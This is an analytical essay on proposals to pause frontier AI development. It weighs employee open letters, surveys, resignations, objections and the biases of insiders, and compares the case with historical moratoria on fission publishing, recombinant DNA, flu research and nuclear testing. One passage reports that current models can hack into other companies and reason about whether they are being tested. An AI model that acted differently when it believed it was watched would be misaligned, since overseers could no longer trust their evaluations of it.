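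Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. OpenAI said that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Meta declined to comment, and Google had not replied when CNN published its report. Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that SpaceXAI was conspicuously missing.

The AI researcher Andrew Trask divided each company's first-day signatures by its headcount on LinkedIn to estimate what share of its employees had signed. Mowshowitz reproduces his figures.

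| Employer | Signatures | Headcount on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4% |

The Google figure is the least reliable because its signatories include people from other parts of the company, such as the cloud business, while the headcount of 10,219 is far too small to cover all of Google. None of these figures is the share of researchers who signed, because the headcounts include lawyers, recruiters and sales staff, a few of whom also signed. If half of Anthropic's employees did technical work and they supplied 90% of its signatures, about 18% of the technical staff would have signed.

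The other 96% were not necessarily opponents. Some had probably not heard of the statement by the first evening. Others may have agreed with it but disliked signing things, or worried about their managers. Under Simmons's conditions for tacit consent, we can infer almost nothing from their silence, because nobody had told them that not signing would count as a vote.

Some people also thought the statement was too weak. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accused its drafters of "softpedaling". They had opened by saying that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this was not guaranteed. Soares compared this to engineers praising a new bridge's effect on commuting when some of them thought the bridge had a 2–20% chance of collapsing and others thought 90%. Mowshowitz replied that the wording was vague on purpose, because a blunter text would have had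 fewer signatures. He is probably right, but the vagueness also makes a signature weaker evidence of what the signer believes.

### What the signatories disagree about

Seventy of the first 1,134 signatories left comments, and the comments show that people could sign without agreeing on much. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks the world is in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and must coordinate to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thinks governments may soon urgently want an international slowdown, or even an indefinite ban. But Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't believe the present pace is dangerous yet, and signed because it might become so.

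Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good. He signed the statement because he would rather have people research and plan pacing than improvise it in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they will not be "expansive or excessive", though he thinks some models' abilities may already justify pacing. Schulman mainly valued the statement because it let everyone see that others were worried too, and he wants the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

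If Congress voted now on a six-month pause, Gao would probably support it and Hadfield might not. The list is therefore good evidence that many people inside the companies want preparations for a slowdown, but not a reliable guide to how many want a pause.

The 2023 open letter had nearly the opposite problem. It asked for a pause, but when two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology interviewed some of the early signatories, many said they had neither expected one nor been calling for one. Most were not chiefly worried about human extinction. All the interviewees thought companies were developing and releasing advanced AI dangerously fast, and they hoped the letter would draw attention to that. Several sympathised with the developers and thought the letter might give them an excuse to slow down. Counting signatures would therefore have overstated support for a pause in 2023,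 though it could understate support in 2026.

### Resigning in protest

Jacob Coxon's name is on the July list. He resigned from Anthropic six weeks later, on 8 September, after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether.

In a post that the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ prints at length in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Coxon tried to explain why people go on building something they think might kill everyone. He wrote that many people at OpenAI have not really absorbed the risks, while people at Anthropic understand them well but believe that nobody else will act responsibly and that they must therefore get there first. Coxon thinks this is too large a gamble for a private company to take on everyone's behalf. He is optimistic about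 agreements between American companies, and thinks preventing a global race might require something as costly as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, though he still owns shares in OpenAI. Giving up that money is good evidence that he means what he says, but it doesn't make him right. His resignation is also not evidence of misconduct, because he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He predicted that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

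Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave the most informative response. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was doing what it could but still had no plan for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger considers the risk from present models low, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, also said Coxon was right.

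Hubinger and Coxon agree about the danger and had access to the same company, but they reached opposite conclusions about whether to keep working there, and Hubinger stayed. Another experiment probably wouldn't settle their disagreement.

### Surveys

A survey avoids some of the problems of open letters, because the people running it choose whom to ask. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. The Romanian site Playtech reports in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* that almost 40% thought frontier development should slow down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle 2026), which apparently describes the same survey, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it. If both describe the same survey, more than a tenth of the respondents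 wanted development to stop.

Even with a random sample of 103 people, the true figure could easily be nine or ten percentage points higher or lower. Who chose to answer matters more. If researchers who wanted a slowdown were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, a result of 40% would mean only 25% of the field wanted one.

The largest earlier survey had many more respondents and found less support for slowing down. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts asked people who had published at leading AI conferences what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. They received 2,778 responses, from about 15% of the people they contacted. About 35% of those who answered the question preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress.

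Opinion may have moved towards slowing down, but the two surveys' samples and questions differ too much to prove it. "Slower" in 2023 also meant slower than the pace that year. Most people who publish papers on AI do not train frontier models, so neither survey is a good guide to what staff at Anthropic or OpenAI would do if someone ordered them to stop.

### The objections

Several of the people who signed in July have doubts about a pause, and their comments contain most of the serious objections to one. The comments don't include objections from anyone hostile enough to refuse to sign.

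Some researchers think the companies exaggerate the danger, as Mark Riedl suggested with his remark about a "hype train." An anonymous Meta employee thought people had overstated the best models' hacking abilities, but still worried about attacks on hospitals. If the danger is small, a pause has drawbacks and prevents very little. The best reply is that many researchers share the worry. In the Cybernews survey, 30% of respondents found it highly plausible that a self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% found it somewhat plausible, and only 8% ruled it out. Nearly half expected AI's long-term effect to be good, so the respondents were not simply hostile to it.

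A pause might also go to waste. Grace Atwood, who works at Anthropic, complained that safety gets brief, well-intentioned attention before everybody is "right back to the race again". She wants the industry to redirect its effort towards safety research, and does not think this requires less research overall. If she is right about how companies behave, six months without new training runs could pass without much progress on safety. Zachary Kenton, who leads a Google team working on how people can supervise AI, is more hopeful. He thinks better oversight methods are achievable and that his field needs time to make them robust. One person Mowshowitz quotes thought a slowdown was pointless until he saw how much AI agents had sped up the best alignment researchers. OpenAI's 11-day pause is modest evidence for the hopeful view, because the company used the time to find and fix security flaws.

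Another common objection, which Amodei made by comparing early models to bacteria, is that safety research needs frontier models. This was a better argument against stopping at GPT-4 than it is against stopping now. Researchers today have models that can hack into other companies and, as Coxon told Mills, think about whether somebody is testing them. Researchers could still study these models during a pause in training stronger ones. The objection still has some force, because a safety method that works on current models might fail on the next generation, and researchers could not find out until training resumed.

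Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, thinks the United States should keep its lead and not slow down while its competitors advance. This objection, that less careful developers would take over, is a strong argument against one company or country pausing alone for long. It doesn't apply to a pause that everyone joins and can verify, and Moore says he would want any slowdown to be international and enforceable. People also tend to overestimate their own carefulness. Coxon described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI" at Anthropic. If staff at both companies believe the other is more reckless, at least one group is wrong.

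A pause would also delay the benefits of AI. Vie McCoy of OpenAI signed the statement but assured followers who favour faster progress that he stood with them "on the side of eliminating death and disease", and promised to fight against a permanent pause. About 60 million people die each year. If we assume, very generously, that a finished AI would prevent all of those deaths, a six-month delay would result in 30 million deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the pause would still prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of 10% would only have to believe that the pause would lower the risk to 9.6%. If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, a reduction of 0.04 points would be enough.

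This reply works only if a pause reduces the risk, which people who fear careless rivals dispute. It also requires treating a small change in everyone's chances as equivalent to the certain deaths of particular patients, which their families might not accept. And it gets weaker as the pause gets longer, because the harm from delay grows every year while the benefit of extra preparation may not.

The remaining objection is that a pause would entrench power. Luke Drago of the AI company Thinking Machines writes that many proposals for a pause would put control of AI into a few hands. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI, who called his endorsement conflicted, is wary of companies capturing their regulators and of what governments might do with AI. His colleague Brandon Houghton points out that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced ones into private use, where few people could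 examine them. These are good reasons to limit who runs a pause and to make it cover internal models, but weaker reasons to forgo one, since a race that one company wins would also concentrate power. Drago signed because he expects a mechanism invented in a crisis to be bad.

### What the developers know best

The epistemic claim is partly true, because developers learn some things before anyone else. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, writes that models do more of his team's work every month and have significantly increased its rate of progress. An outsider could not have measured that. Developers also know best what a stop would interrupt, such as whether a half-finished training run could restart without much loss or which security projects need the same engineers.

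But the people who have this inside knowledge disagree widely, which suggests that it doesn't settle whether to stop. Gao, Hadfield and Sawyer all work on frontier AI, but one sees a deadly race, one sees no danger yet, and one worries about the remedy. Outsiders can also acquire a good deal of this knowledge, as METR did when its staff got employee-like access at Anthropic.

The developers are experts on only part of the argument. Their knowledge of machine learning helps them judge how capable the models are and whether safety research could make progress without stronger ones. But Joseph has no more authority than any other well-read citizen on whether China would honour an agreement. A diplomat or an intelligence analyst would be better placed to judge that, and economists and doctors would know more about the benefits that a delay would postpone.

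Even the 10% figure depends only partly on technical knowledge. Hubinger knows how far alignment research has got, which should give his estimate some weight. But he also has to guess what governments, criminals and rival companies will do over a decade, and nobody has a checkable record of successful predictions about human extinction.

Technical knowledge can't determine how much risk the public should bear. An engineer can say that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, but the people who would drive over it have a better claim to decide whether 1% is acceptable. Some developers say much the same. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI notes that his company wants democratic processes, rather than individual laboratories, to decide the pace of progress, and says he strongly agrees.

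Polls suggest that the public would choose a slower pace. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. In September the polling firm Data for Progress found that 68% of likely voters supported the bill by Sanders and Casar and 25% opposed it. According to Common Dreams, the bill would halt advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules.

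But people answer polls quickly, and these respondents did not have to say what they would give up for a slower pace. Landemore and Tang would rather ask a citizens' assembly, chosen to represent humanity's diversity and independent of both governments and AI companies. Its members would have time to question experts before reaching a view. Developers would be among the witnesses, a role that suits their expertise.

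### Money, selection and fear

A good witness should also have no stake in the answer, and few people at these companies qualify. Employees own shares whose value might fall if development stopped, which gives them a reason to play down the danger, or at least to avoid thinking about it. But money can also bias them in the other direction. Saying that a product could end the world implies that it is extremely powerful, which may impress investors. And a pause that kept the companies in their current order would suit the staff of the leading company.

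Selection also skews opinion within AI companies in both directions. People who think it wrong to build frontier AI are unlikely to apply for jobs doing it, so those with the strongest objections are underrepresented. People who think AI is overrated are underrepresented too, because they find other work. The staff may therefore overestimate how much the technology matters, for good and for ill, compared with equally skilled scientists elsewhere. Anthropic in particular recruits people who worry about catastrophe, which may be one reason its share of signatures was three times OpenAI's.

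Fear of reprisal mostly suppresses criticism. Nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories stayed anonymous, although the statement was mild and both Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. Coxon says that many executives and senior researchers speak cautiously to the press but admit in private that they are frightened. But an employee whose chief executive has already signed, as Amodei had, might feel more awkward refusing than agreeing.

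Testimony affected by these biases is still evidence, but a warning that goes against the speaker's interests should count for much more than a reassurance that serves them. Suppose that an employee with valuable shares would publicly call for a slowdown 30% of the time if the danger were serious and 10% of the time if it were not. A listener who started out 50% confident that the danger is serious should become 75% confident after hearing such a call. If the employee instead said that everything was fine, the listener's confidence should fall only to 44%, because employees would usually say so in either case.

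The effect mostly disappears if warnings are good publicity. If the employee would call for a slowdown 25% of the time even when there was no danger, the call should raise confidence only to about 55%. This problem affects Coxon's warning less than Amodei's, because Coxon no longer had Anthropic shares to promote. By the same reasoning, a university scientist who has no shares and concludes that a pause is unnecessary deserves extra weight.

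A thousand signatures are also not a thousand separate pieces of evidence, because people who share an office, a chat channel and a set of test results tend to make the same mistakes. A few researchers at different institutions who reached the same conclusion from different evidence could be more persuasive than another hundred names from Anthropic.

### When an objection is only a refusal

An objection is evidence against a pause if its reasoning would be just as good coming from someone with nothing to lose from a pause. One such objection is that safety methods that work on today's models may fail on stronger ones. Researchers could investigate this by checking how well past methods carried over from one generation to the next. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, makes another when she warns that arbitrary thresholds could miss the real risks while stifling innovation.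 She wants any limit to rest on measurements, so a regulator could answer her by publishing the measurements and showing that they predict harm.

If hundreds of engineers said "I would quit if you stopped us," a government would learn that a pause might be hard to enforce, and it should plan for that. But it would learn nothing about whether the models are dangerous or whether six months of preparation would help. If officials treated the threat as a reason to think the pause mistaken, any group could win the argument by making a threat.

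Sometimes only later behaviour shows which kind of objection a developer was making. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote that "we can't do this unless everyone does", and many executives have said something similar. That is a real argument against stopping alone while rivals are still training. If inspectors confirmed that the rivals had stopped, a developer that had used it would need a new argument for continuing.

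## Past moratoria in science and whether the scientists agreed

Frédéric Joliot led a team of nuclear physicists in Paris, and colleagues in the United States had asked him to stop publishing results that might help somebody build an atomic bomb. In April 1939 he accepted the principle but argued that an agreement could work only if every laboratory able to do the research joined it. He went on publishing, and the plan collapsed. Since then scientists, governments and one American city have tried to stop other kinds of research, sometimes with the researchers' agreement and sometimes without it.

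### Nuclear fission, 1939 and 1940

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that a neutron could split a uranium atom. If each split released more than one new neutron, these could split other atoms, and the resulting chain reaction might release enough energy to power or destroy a city. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had feared something like this for years. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart used private papers and interviews to reconstruct how Szilard responded.

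On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot from New York, warning him that the work might lead to bombs and telling him that a cable might follow. The two men were on good terms, and in an earlier letter Joliot (1937) had offered Szilard the use of his laboratory for an experiment. But weeks passed without a cable, and the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

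Szilard also had to persuade his colleagues at Columbia University. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, first answered "Nuts!" He thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but after a long discussion he agreed to go along with the majority, because "after all this is a democracy". Bostrom and colleagues recommend much the same rule for such disputes.

On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed proposal to Paris. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised their support, and a group in Washington agreed to hold back its papers. Niels Bohr also agreed, although he doubted that anyone could keep such a secret from military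 experts. Szilard now needed little more than the agreement of the French.

Joliot's team replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because the American press had already reported similar results from Washington. They had misunderstood, since the Washington group had seen a different, harmless kind of neutron. They also had other reasons to refuse. Joliot disliked secrecy in science, and if somebody else published first, his team might lose the credit and the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They doubted that everybody would honour an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. In a letter later that month, Joliot pointed out that other people were also working on the question.

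Joliot and Fermi both believed that physicists everywhere were racing them, but according to Weart only Columbia was then doing a similar experiment. Joliot had better reason to doubt that the secret would last, because German chemists had discovered fission. On 22 April his team published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. Physicists in Germany and Britain alerted their governments, and both countries started official research. The Americans had held back their own papers for about three weeks.

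In June 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin succeeded by going to the journals instead. He asked their editors to send him every paper on fission before printing it, so a committee of physicists could decide which to withhold. The authors would get credit later. Within weeks the committee controlled everything Americans published on fission. The US government took no part. Breit's plan needed only a few editors to cooperate, while Szilard's had needed a promise from every laboratory. The German advance through France had also changed people's minds. The physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier.

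Secrecy may have affected the war. Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that carbon would work in a nuclear reactor. German physicists got the same measurement wrong, gave up on carbon, and never obtained enough heavy water to use in its place. The Americans stopped publishing their results but continued the research, and five years later they had a bomb.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

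By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Some worried that they might accidentally create a germ that resisted antibiotics or caused cancer. The president of the National Academy of Sciences asked Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, for advice, and Berg met a small group of colleagues in April 1974. In a letter that *Science* published on 26 July, they asked scientists throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiments until somebody had assessed the hazards. The first would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second would have put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria.

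Any laboratory could have refused to observe the moratorium on recombinant DNA research. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested but that the moratorium was "universally observed". Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this is hard to prove, but there are good reasons to think most scientists complied. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the main technique and had the most to gain from using it, both signed the letter calling for the moratorium.

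The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk. Lawyers at the meeting warned that they might have to pay for injuries, which made strict rules more attractive. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, issued guidelines based on the same idea. The guidelines sorted laboratories into four levels of containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, secure enough for the deadliest germs. A university that ignored them could lose its grants.

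Critics of Asilomar objected that the scientists had defined the problem too narrowly. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), the organisers' report, describes the meeting's purpose as reviewing progress and discussing how to deal with "potential biohazards". The organisers left out biological weapons and the question of whether anyone should alter human genes. Once the question was how to keep bacteria inside a laboratory, only people who understood bacteria seemed qualified to answer it. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists had been making public policy in private. Scholars such as Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut have since argued that this narrow definition of the problem makes Asilomar a bad model for governing new technology.

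The scientists at Asilomar probably would not have agreed within four days if they had also discussed germ warfare and human evolution. But they could settle only the question they had chosen to discuss, and people who lived near the laboratories still wanted to know why nobody had consulted them.

### The Cambridge city council

In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city council held hearings on 23 June, the day the NIH released its guidelines, and on 7 July. Residents had a slogan, "No recombination without representation", according to Cambridge Day (2026). The council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. Some later accounts describe a moratorium on all recombinant DNA research, which is probably a simplification.

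Harvard's scientists disagreed. George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the laboratory, pointed out that the building was 50 years old and had ants he thought nobody could get rid of. He called the council's September extension of the moratorium "very important but largely symbolic", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban*. The biologist Matthew Meselson did not object to giving the city's review board a reasonable amount of time.

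The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* puts the extension at three months, while its *Red Tape and DNA* puts it at four. Four fits better, because the council did not adopt permanent rules until February 1977, seven months after the first vote.

Those rules came from a panel of citizens, who recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with some extra precautions. One addition, in the ordinance from the Cambridge City Council (1977), required each institution to write a manual of its procedures. Mayor Alfred Vellucci had wanted to ban the research completely, but he voted for the ordinance, which passed unanimously (The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*). Harvard disliked the experience enough to lobby for federal rules instead.

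Cambridge stopped the research without asking the scientists' permission, but relied heavily on their work when it wrote its own rules. Cambridge Day says the debate led to the city's boom in biotechnology. MIT would probably have attracted the companies anyway, but local regulation clearly did not drive them away.

### Influenza, 2012 to 2017

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. After a public outcry, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other researchers announced on 20 January 2012 that they would pause such experiments for 60 days. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the research and to let governments review their policies.

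The researchers extended the pause and then ended it in January 2013, after about a year, though those in the United States or with American funding were to wait until the government had set its rules. The agreement was quick and fairly easy to reach because few laboratories did this kind of work and the heads of the most important ones signed, but it also let the people whose work had caused the alarm decide when the pause should end.

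The US government was less accommodating in 2014, after federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. On 17 October the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. Some scientists had campaigned for the government to curtail such experiments until it had assessed the risks. Others had campaigned against restrictions, insisting that existing safeguards were adequate and that the research helped prepare for pandemics.

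The funding pause lasted until 19 December 2017, when the NIH adopted a new procedure for reviewing risky proposals. The pause stopped 21 projects, but the NIH later let ten continue. Some of those concerned MERS, which researchers needed to study in animals to develop treatments. The government had drawn the category too broadly and needed the objectors' expertise to correct it.

The restriction applied only to work with federal money. Officials asked other scientists to pause but could not make them. American money gave the government some influence abroad, including over Fouchier's laboratory, which had NIH funding. The government had no such influence over a laboratory in Harbin, China, that had published experiments on hybrid flu viruses in 2013. When President Trump ordered another funding pause in May 2025, he also asked officials for a strategy to control dangerous research that received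 no federal money.

### Nuclear tests, 1992 onwards

The United States carried out 1,054 explosive nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*. Two laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, designed the explosive part of every American warhead. Their leaders had long opposed a ban on testing because they wanted to be sure the weapons were safe and would work. In 1978 the directors of both laboratories met President Carter and helped talk him out of a test ban.

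They lost the argument in 1992. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and Russia and France had already stopped testing. On 3 August the Senate voted 68–26 to suspend American tests for nine months and end them after 1996, despite a White House veto threat (Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate*). The Independent reported that supporters of the moratorium attached it to a bill President Bush badly wanted. Bush signed the bill, which also funded a giant particle accelerator in Texas, on 2 October.

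Congress enforced the moratorium through the budget. The amendment, printed in the Congressional Record, let the government fund a nuclear test only if the test met the amendment's conditions. As a concession to the laboratories, it allowed them to carry out up to 15 tests after the nine months and before 30 September 1996, mainly to fix problems with safety and reliability. Britain, which had no test site of its own, could share three of them (Arms Control Today's *Decision to End US Nuclear Testing* (2019)). *The CTBT and the Origin of the Moratorium* (2021) explains that the limit was five tests a year.

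The laboratories carried out none of the 15 nuclear tests. In July 1993 President Clinton extended the moratorium by 15 months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Adds 15 Months to Ban on Nuclear Tests*. He later extended it again.

The directors became more important when Clinton wanted a permanent ban. In August 1995 he announced that he would seek a treaty against all nuclear explosions, however small, and said that the directors had assured him they could maintain the weapons without testing. In return, the laboratories got a programme costing about $4.5 billion a year, which paid for some of the world's fastest computers and a huge laser. The directors would also help certify the weapons every year. If the government could no longer certify an important weapon, the president could consider leaving the treaty. A president would have found it hard to ignore the directors, even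 though they did not have a veto.

Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, but it needed the approval of two thirds of the Senate. At a hearing in October 1999, the directors of the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories were more cautious than Clinton had been. They thought the new programme for maintaining warheads without tests was likely to work but could not guarantee it. Paul Robinson, who ran a third weapons laboratory, Sandia, emphasised the uncertainty of giving up tests. Six days later the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48. Opponents quoted the directors, but nearly all Republicans voted against the treaty and nearly all Democrats for it, so firmer assurances might not have saved it.

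American testing did not restart after the vote. Moniz (2022) notes in *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz on the 30th Anniversary* that only North Korea had tested a weapon since 1998. Trump said in October 2025 that he had ordered tests to resume, but his energy secretary said the tests in preparation would not involve nuclear explosions. The nine-month pause, which the laboratories opposed, had by then lasted more than 30 years, partly because the government gave them other work.

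### The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1952

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the US government asked a committee of its senior scientific advisers whether to rush the development of a hydrogen bomb, which could be up to 1,000 times as powerful as an atomic bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the design of the first atomic bombs, chaired the committee. None of the eight members at the meeting supported a crash programme.

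The members disagreed about whether their restraint should depend on the Soviet Union. In the report of the General Advisory Committee (1949), six members wrote that such a bomb "should never be produced", whatever the Soviet Union did. They thought existing atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", but their support for restraint was conditional. They wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it, and thought the United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

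The Atomic Energy Commission, which would have to run the programme, was also divided. Three of its five members told President Truman not to go ahead for the time being, and two wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly first and build the bomb if that failed. The commission's memorandum, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), warned that the programme would need the support of the scientific community, and that scientists were unlikely to give it unless their leaders agreed with the policy.

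Truman approved the hydrogen bomb project on 31 January 1950, after a seven-minute meeting. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) describes how the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Defense Department and leading members of Congress had pressed him to do so. His secretary of state, Dean Acheson, could not see how to persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. Truman had also forbidden government scientists to discuss the subject publicly, so the public heard little from the people who knew most about it. In a poll taken around the time of the announcement, 73% supported the decision and 18% opposed it.

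In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) said that work on the bomb would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. In July, Truman (1950) asked Congress for $260 million for new plants to produce the materials.

Some physicists refused to help. Hans Bethe, one of the most respected, told the director of Los Alamos that developing the hydrogen bomb was morally wrong. But Edward Teller was recruiting others, and most of the physicists at Los Alamos supported the project. Bethe joined the project after the Korean War began and Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that would work. The United States tested the bomb in November 1952, three years after the advisers' report, and Truman announced in January 1953 that the country had developed it (*President Truman announces U.S. has developed hydrogen bomb* (2009)).

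The advisers had no veto and never organised a strike, so this case is better evidence about advice than about refusal. It does suggest that a strike would have been hard, because scientists who refused could slow the project only if the government could not replace them, and scientists were divided enough that it could. Galison and Bernstein show that several of the advisers had also changed their minds more than once. Oppenheimer and Fermi had both supported work on the hydrogen bomb during the war.

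### What the researchers' agreement added

| Attempt to stop | Who proposed it | Who could refuse | Did researchers agree? | What stopped, and for how long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939 | Szilard | Any laboratory | Most of those asked; not Joliot | A few papers, about three weeks | Joliot's decision to publish |
| Fission papers, 1940 | Breit | Editors and authors | Yes | Sensitive publications, for the rest of the war | State secrecy replaced it |
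| Hydrogen bomb, 1949 | Government advisers | The president | Divided | Nothing | Truman's decision |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Berg and colleagues | Any laboratory | Mostly, despite protests | Two kinds of experiment, seven months | Asilomar |
| Cambridge, 1976 | City council | The universities, at the risk of a ban | Divided | P3 and P4 work in one city, seven months | A local ordinance |
| Influenza, 2012 | Flu researchers | Any laboratory | Yes | Experiments on spreading H5N1, one year | The researchers |
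| Influenza, 2014 | White House | Anyone without federal money | Divided | At first 21 projects, just over three years | A new review procedure |
| Nuclear tests, 1992 | Congress | The president, by a veto | The laboratories objected | All American tests, more than 30 years | Still in force at its 30th anniversary |

Researchers can stop sooner than a government can make them, mainly because they notice a danger earlier. The flu researchers paused within months of the first public alarm, but the White House waited almost three years, until after accidents had occurred. But officials can be just as quick once they decide to act. The Cambridge council imposed its moratorium two weeks after its first hearing.

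The rules were also better when researchers helped write them. Biologists designed the containment levels that the NIH adopted, and the citizens of Cambridge kept them. The government's 2014 definition of risky virus research was so broad that the NIH exempted nearly half of the projects it had stopped. This is a reason to consult researchers, which can be done without giving them a veto.

Scientists' agreement mattered most when nobody could check whether they complied. Anybody with a modest laboratory could have broken the 1974 moratorium without being caught, so it depended on biologists' willingness to observe it. Many objectors apparently protested but still complied. Not every biologist had consented, but enough of the leading ones had that defying them might have harmed a career.

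The moratoria researchers chose for themselves were all narrow, and the two that halted experiments lasted a year or less. The longest moratorium in the table began against the wishes of the laboratories it affected. Researchers who agree to stop usually expect to decide when to resume, and they have more reason than most people to want to resume.

### What took its place

When researchers did not agree to a moratorium, governments mostly enforced one by withholding money. Congress stopped nuclear tests by refusing to pay for them, and the White House did the same with virus research. This works well when the government is the only customer, as it is for nuclear weapons, but less well when a scientist can find another sponsor. Control over funding also meant that the government could pay for a hydrogen bomb whether or not its 1949 advisers approved.

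The NIH guidelines were a condition of federal grants, so a private company could ignore them. Cambridge passed an ordinance that applied to any institution that wanted to use recombinant DNA in the city, though a company could have avoided it by moving across the river to Boston.

Detection was most useful between countries. Seismometers can record an underground nuclear explosion from abroad, so when Russia promised in 1993 to continue its moratorium as long as the other nuclear powers did, each country could check whether the others were keeping their word. Nobody had a comparable way to find out which experiments biologists were running.

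### How far the cases resemble AI

None of the five cases involved companies that earned most of their income from the work that was to stop. Sales and private investment fund frontier AI developers, so Congress could not stop their training runs by cancelling a grant. The Cambridge ordinance is a closer model for AI than the nuclear moratorium because it applied to private companies as well as to federally funded universities.

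Commercial rivalry probably makes voluntary restraint harder. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts AI with Asilomar and argues that scientific rivals may be able to hold back but commercial rivals rarely do. It cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. The timing of the DNA moratorium supports this argument. Boyer signed Berg's letter before he co-founded Genentech, the first big company in the field, in 1976, more than a year after Asilomar. Nobody knows whether he would have signed if he had already had shareholders.

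But Joliot's team had no shareholders and still refused a very modest request, because they were competing with other scientists for credit for their discovery and money for the next one. Szilard and his friends understood this, so they proposed that journals record who had been first. Szilard later suggested paying young physicists to make up for what they lost by not publishing. AI companies would need a different reassurance, for example that no rival could use the pause to take their customers.

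The number of actors is more encouraging. A few American and Chinese companies do most frontier training, so a pause would involve about as many parties as the nuclear test ban did at first, and far fewer than the DNA moratorium. Joliot's French team published in 1939 partly because it thought everyone was about to find the same result, when only one other laboratory was close. An AI company may be equally wrong about how close its competitors are, and it has better reasons than Joliot did to find out before acting.

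Outsiders can detect AI development more easily than biological research but less easily than nuclear tests, because they can see a large data centre but not the work inside it.

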